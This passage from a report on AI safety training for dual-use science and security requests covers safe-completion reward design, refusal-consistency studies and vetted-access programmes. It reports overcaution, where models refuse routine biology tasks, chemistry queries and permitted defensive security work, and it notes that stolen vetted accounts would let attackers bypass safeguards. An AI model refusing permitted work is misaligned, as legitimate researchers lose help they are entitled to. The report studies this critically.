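| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a minor breach | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Full answer with a serious breach | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The safe partial answer earns the most reward. For a harmless request, a full answer would score 1 on both measures and earn the highest possible reward, so the formula also discourages needless caution.

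Safe-completion training should make a model more consistent. Under refusal training, two wordings of the fireworks question could carry opposite labels, and the model would learn to treat them differently. Under safe-completion training, an answer that withholds the figures earns about the same reward for either wording, although the graders also see the request and could still react to its phrasing. Any remaining flips should frustrate users less, because the model switches between a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives rather than between a full answer and a flat refusal.

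The formula is weak where the possible harm is enormous, because the reward never falls below zero and a catastrophic answer is penalised no more than a completely useless one. Suppose a full answer has a 30% chance of a safety score of 0 and otherwise scores 1. It earns 0.7 on average, more than the partial answer's 0.6, so training would favour the full answer. That risk may be acceptable for a question about fireworks, but not for one about a pandemic pathogen.

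### What OpenAI found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training method. They also compared two production models, GPT-5 and o3, but these differ in design, training data and general ability as well.

| Result | Controlled comparison | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
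| Safety on dual-use prompts from ChatGPT | Higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Safety on 620 biology-risk prompts | About the same | Substantially higher |
| Helpfulness of safe answers to those 620 prompts (1–4 scale) | About 0.5 higher | Higher |
| Share of answers that people rated safe | 90%, up from 87% | 90%, up from 85% |
| How often people found each model more helpful | 53% against 30% | 56% against 32% |
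| Answers that people rated clearly unsafe | 33% fewer | 50% fewer |

The 9-point gain comes from the sample of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. Because GPT-5 was generally stronger, some of that gain would probably have appeared without the new training. In biology, the controlled comparison supports the narrower claim that the method made answers more useful at the same level of safety.

In the production comparison, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the 620 biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers in total, so the number with those ratings fell by more than the percentages suggest. Unsafe answers also became less severe in the controlled comparison, which is some evidence that the training contributed.

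In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a full point on the four-point scale. Most of that rise could come from more informative refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. The new method did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

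The human ratings are valuable because OpenAI's graders used the same policy as its training, so a model could learn to satisfy that policy's wording. Three to five people who had not seen the policy compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

None of this measures consistency directly. Yuan and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts, enough to show how often a model changes its decision when given the same request again, but they reported averages instead. They also show GPT-5's answer to only one of the two fireworks questions, so readers can't tell whether it would have treated both alike.

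### General answers can still be unsafe

In OpenSafeIntent, the test with five wordings of each dual-use request, Uppaal and colleagues sorted the 20 models' answers by approach. They found that general answers were no safer than direct ones, which is a harder problem for the method.

| How the model responded | Share of dual-use responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the risky topic in general terms | 22.0% | 58.1% |
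| Recast the request as a safer task and helped with that | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Answered the original request directly | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Suppose someone asks which swimming-pool chemicals react dangerously. A general answer might describe the kinds of reaction and why they are dangerous, while a recast answer would explain how to store the chemicals and what to do after a spill. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a general answer, even without instructions, can keep the risky framing of the request and reveal a useful mechanism or weak point.

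If the general answers had been unsafe only as often as the recast ones, the share of all dual-use responses judged unsafe would have fallen from about 34% to 25%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the models chose how to respond and may have given general answers to the requests that were hardest to recast. Researchers could measure how much of the difference the approach causes by telling a model which approach to use on each request.

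The judge was also a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it tended to underrate the harm in dual-use answers. The researchers checked it against human ratings of answers from only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Still, ordinary grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. For them to do so, assuming the judge was right about the general answers, it must have missed a serious problem in nearly half of the recast answers it called safe.

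More fundamentally, the two research teams may mean different things by "unsafe". OpenAI asks whether an answer meaningfully facilitates harm, while Sonnet 4.6 scored the severity of harm. Explaining how a poison works reveals a mechanism, as toxicology lectures do. If the pharmacology student asks how nerve agents stop a person breathing, a reply about first aid is safer but doesn't answer the question. Recasting is therefore a better default for requests for a method than for requests for an explanation.

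OpenSafeIntent also has the clearest published results on a 2026 model with safe-completion training, GPT-5.4. Safe answers were scored for helpfulness, and unsafe answers counted as zero. On dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63, the highest of the 20 models, against an average of 0.48. It also wrote the prompts, which may have helped it. When its answers to all wordings of a request were safe, the most and least helpful differed by only 0.08, about half the average difference. With unsafe answers included, the difference was 0.27, close to the average of 0.29.

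GPT-5.4 was therefore consistent as long as it followed the policy, but rewording a request could still lead it to break the policy. OpenAI does not appear to have replied to these findings, and nobody seems to have repeated the controlled comparison on a newer model.

### Clearer rules, and time to think about them

A clearer rule can settle what a policy means, but people who fully understand the policy may still disagree about a case. The security experts in CyberDualEval did so despite detailed instructions.

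The best evidence from a working product is Anthropic's rewrite of the rules for Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic expected the filter to interrupt far fewer everyday requests, such as questions about lab results or symptoms. But it retrained the filter at the same time, so the 85% fall in switches to a weaker model can't be attributed to the clearer rules alone.

Reasoning about the policy before answering may help a model apply better rules, but it does not always make refusals consistent. OpenAI used this method, which it calls deliberative alignment, for o3, and o3 still responded differently to the two wordings of the fireworks question. Once o3 had read the second wording as a request about an explosive device, refusing was correct under the policy. If o3 made a mistake, it was in how it read the request, and more reasoning about the policy would not have corrected that.

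GPT-5.4 has nearly the opposite problem, since it often recognised afterwards that a request called for a limited answer. Having such a model decide how to respond in a separate step, before it starts writing, might prevent some unsafe detail, but it could also make the model more cautious. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge biology tasks before starting work, GPT-5.5 rejected many more routine tasks than when it was simply given them.

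Chemistry tests by Wang and colleagues showed that more reasoning doesn't reliably make models either stricter or more permissive. A developer that relies on reasoning to make refusals more consistent would therefore have to test each model at every effort level it sells.

### Tests with matched and reworded requests

Matched requests let a developer see what a model is reacting to. The right result depends on what the test changes. OpenSafeIntent changes the purpose but keeps the task the same, so the answer should change. RefusalBench makes the target of a protein-design task more dangerous, so the model should become more careful. SynthRefusal presents the same molecule in four notations, so the decision should stay the same.

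To separate the effect of wording from chance, a tester has to repeat each wording as well. Suppose a model refuses one wording with probability *p* and another with probability *q*. Two answers to different wordings disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers to the same wording disagree, on average across the two, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

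(*p* − *q*)²,

which is the part due to wording.

For example, suppose a model refuses one wording of a question 90% of the time and another wording 30% of the time. Two answers to different wordings then disagree 66% of the time, while two answers to the same wording disagree 30% of the time on average. Wording accounts for the difference of 36 percentage points, which is the square of the 0.6 gap between the refusal rates. If the model refuses both wordings half the time, both disagreement rates are 50% and wording has no effect, although a student would find the model just as erratic.

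The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Suppose the developer has the model decide five times and follows the majority. In the first example, disagreement between repeats of the same wording falls from 30% to about 14%, but disagreement between the two wordings rises from 66% to about 83%. The vote reduces the effect of chance, which makes the model treat the two wordings differently more consistently. To fix that, the developer has to train the model on both wordings.

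There is some direct evidence that such training works. Matched training examples sharply cut wrong refusals in experiments by López-Ávila and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues. Token Inoculation, which teaches a model the answers it must withhold, cut wrong refusals in virology. All these results come from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of the teams measured how often rewording a dual-use science question changes whether the model refuses.

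Developers who score consistency also need to measure accuracy, because rewarding consistency alone could easily produce a model like Muse Spark 1.1, which refused almost every molecule.

### Verified access

Verified access can give a model rough information about who is asking, which training can't provide. The decision rule for uplift shows why this helps. In the example with an uplift of 0.001, one malicious user in 100,000 was enough to make refusal the better choice, because the expected harm was 10 and the benefit was 2. If vetting cuts the malicious share to one in a million, the expected harm falls to 1 and the model should answer.

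The calculation assumes that vetted users gain no more from an answer than anyone else. If they are skilled enough that the uplift is 0.01, the expected harm returns to 10. Vetting selects people with laboratories and training, who could do the most with a detailed answer. The people in the misuse cases Anthropic released in September included scientists. Credential checks therefore also need some check on what people do afterwards.

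The clearest example of this arrangement is Anthropic's two strongest products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on biology and security. Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations it has vetted through separate programmes for security and the life sciences. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. A scientist whose work resembles those tasks would gain little from being vetted. Anthropic lists only Mythos's scores for designing new proteins and rediscovering known software flaws, presumably because Fable's safeguards would block much of that work.

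The rules for security are the most detailed. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, which cover its recent Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
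| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, and provide evidence of its work, such as an accreditation. The US government helps review applications for the top tier. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and requests with a stated malicious purpose remain off limits for everyone.

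Defense Access partly makes up for the filters' mistakes. It covers malware analysis and incident response, both of which Anthropic had classed as benign when it published the rules for Fable 5's security filter. So a defender may have to show a passport to get reliable help with work that the company never meant to block. Even after verification, Anthropic warns, users may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work.

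OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations, and gives them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and reverse-engineering attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

For biology, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for organisations such as Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work, such as interpreting protocols and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research has different safeguards and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. The looser safeguards make a large difference, at least in chemistry,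 where an earlier GPT-Rosalind refused far fewer requests about controlled substances than GPT-5.5 did.

It is hard to say how many people these programmes reach, because neither company appears to have published how many people apply or how many it turns away. In June 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had extended Mythos Preview, the first model in the series, to more than 200 companies and governments. *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement of that expansion, refers to millions of organisations and developers that are vulnerable to cyberattacks. The programme has since opened to individuals, so the number with access is probably much higher now.

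Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* proposes reaching more organizations indirectly, by building the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Under the current rules, a security firm can use Claude on a customer's behalf if the firm gets separate approval and the customer never prompts the model. This arrangement would help a hospital find a flaw in its network, but the hospital's engineers still couldn't ask the model about it.

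### Who gets left out

Students and small laboratories have the most trouble qualifying. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is only for laboratories at American universities, and the head of the laboratory or a designated lead must apply. A toxicology student in Nairobi would instead need a university or employer with a business agreement. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* lists "institutionally supervised scientific education" among the approved uses, so a class could qualify. But the form also asks about channels for reporting misconduct and controls on insider risk, which a three-person laboratory is unlikely to have of its own.

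OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it offers select institutions a less restricted service. It also sponsors GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which accepts academic applicants. R&D World reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using the model to help design medical countermeasures. Neither program does much to help someone who just wants to understand a lecture.

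Anthropic's security programme is more open. An independent researcher can get Defense Access, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been in business for a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. Cost is still one barrier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that needing both approval and "a hefty wallet" has widened the gap between well-funded defenders and the rest.

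The arrangement also gives two companies a lot of power over other people's work. A security firm with access to the strongest model may find flaws that its competitors can't, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access as it chooses. Governments can also interrupt access. In 2026, Anthropic's vetted customers lost all access to Mythos 5, and the company restored it to some American organisations only after the US government approved.

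### Privacy and stolen accounts

Verification and the monitoring that comes with it both require people to give up information. By default, Mythos users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A security team's data may describe flaws in its own systems that it hasn't yet fixed. Anthropic lets some customers keep existing exemptions, and plans a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. University laboratories on OpenAI's academic plan don't automatically get the privacy protections that large companies do, which could rule out some work with patient records.

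Approved accounts are also worth stealing. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a warning from Justin Beals, founder of the security firm Strike Graph, that organisations with access to powerful models could become targets. The risk grows as the programme expands. As a hypothetical example, if 200 organisations each had 75 approved users and attackers took over one account in 1,000 each year, they would gain 15 accounts with loosened safeguards each year. Resellers of illicit model access already exist, and these accounts would presumably fetch a high price.

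Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key is useful for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys for this tier and require phishing-resistant authentication. These measures do little against an approved employee who misuses the model, which is why background checks and monitoring matter more in the higher tiers.

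### Models that anyone can run

Vetting has no effect on someone who downloads a capable model and runs it privately. If an open model already answers a request well, a commercial model adds almost no help, and requiring a passport first mainly inconveniences honest users. Some open models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, rarely refuse, though their chemistry answers can still be wrong.

The objection is weaker where the commercial models are well ahead, but the lead may be short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some could release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. On that estimate, restricted access gives defenders a head start of about a year at most. In security, they can use the time to find and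 patch flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The same head start is worth less in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.
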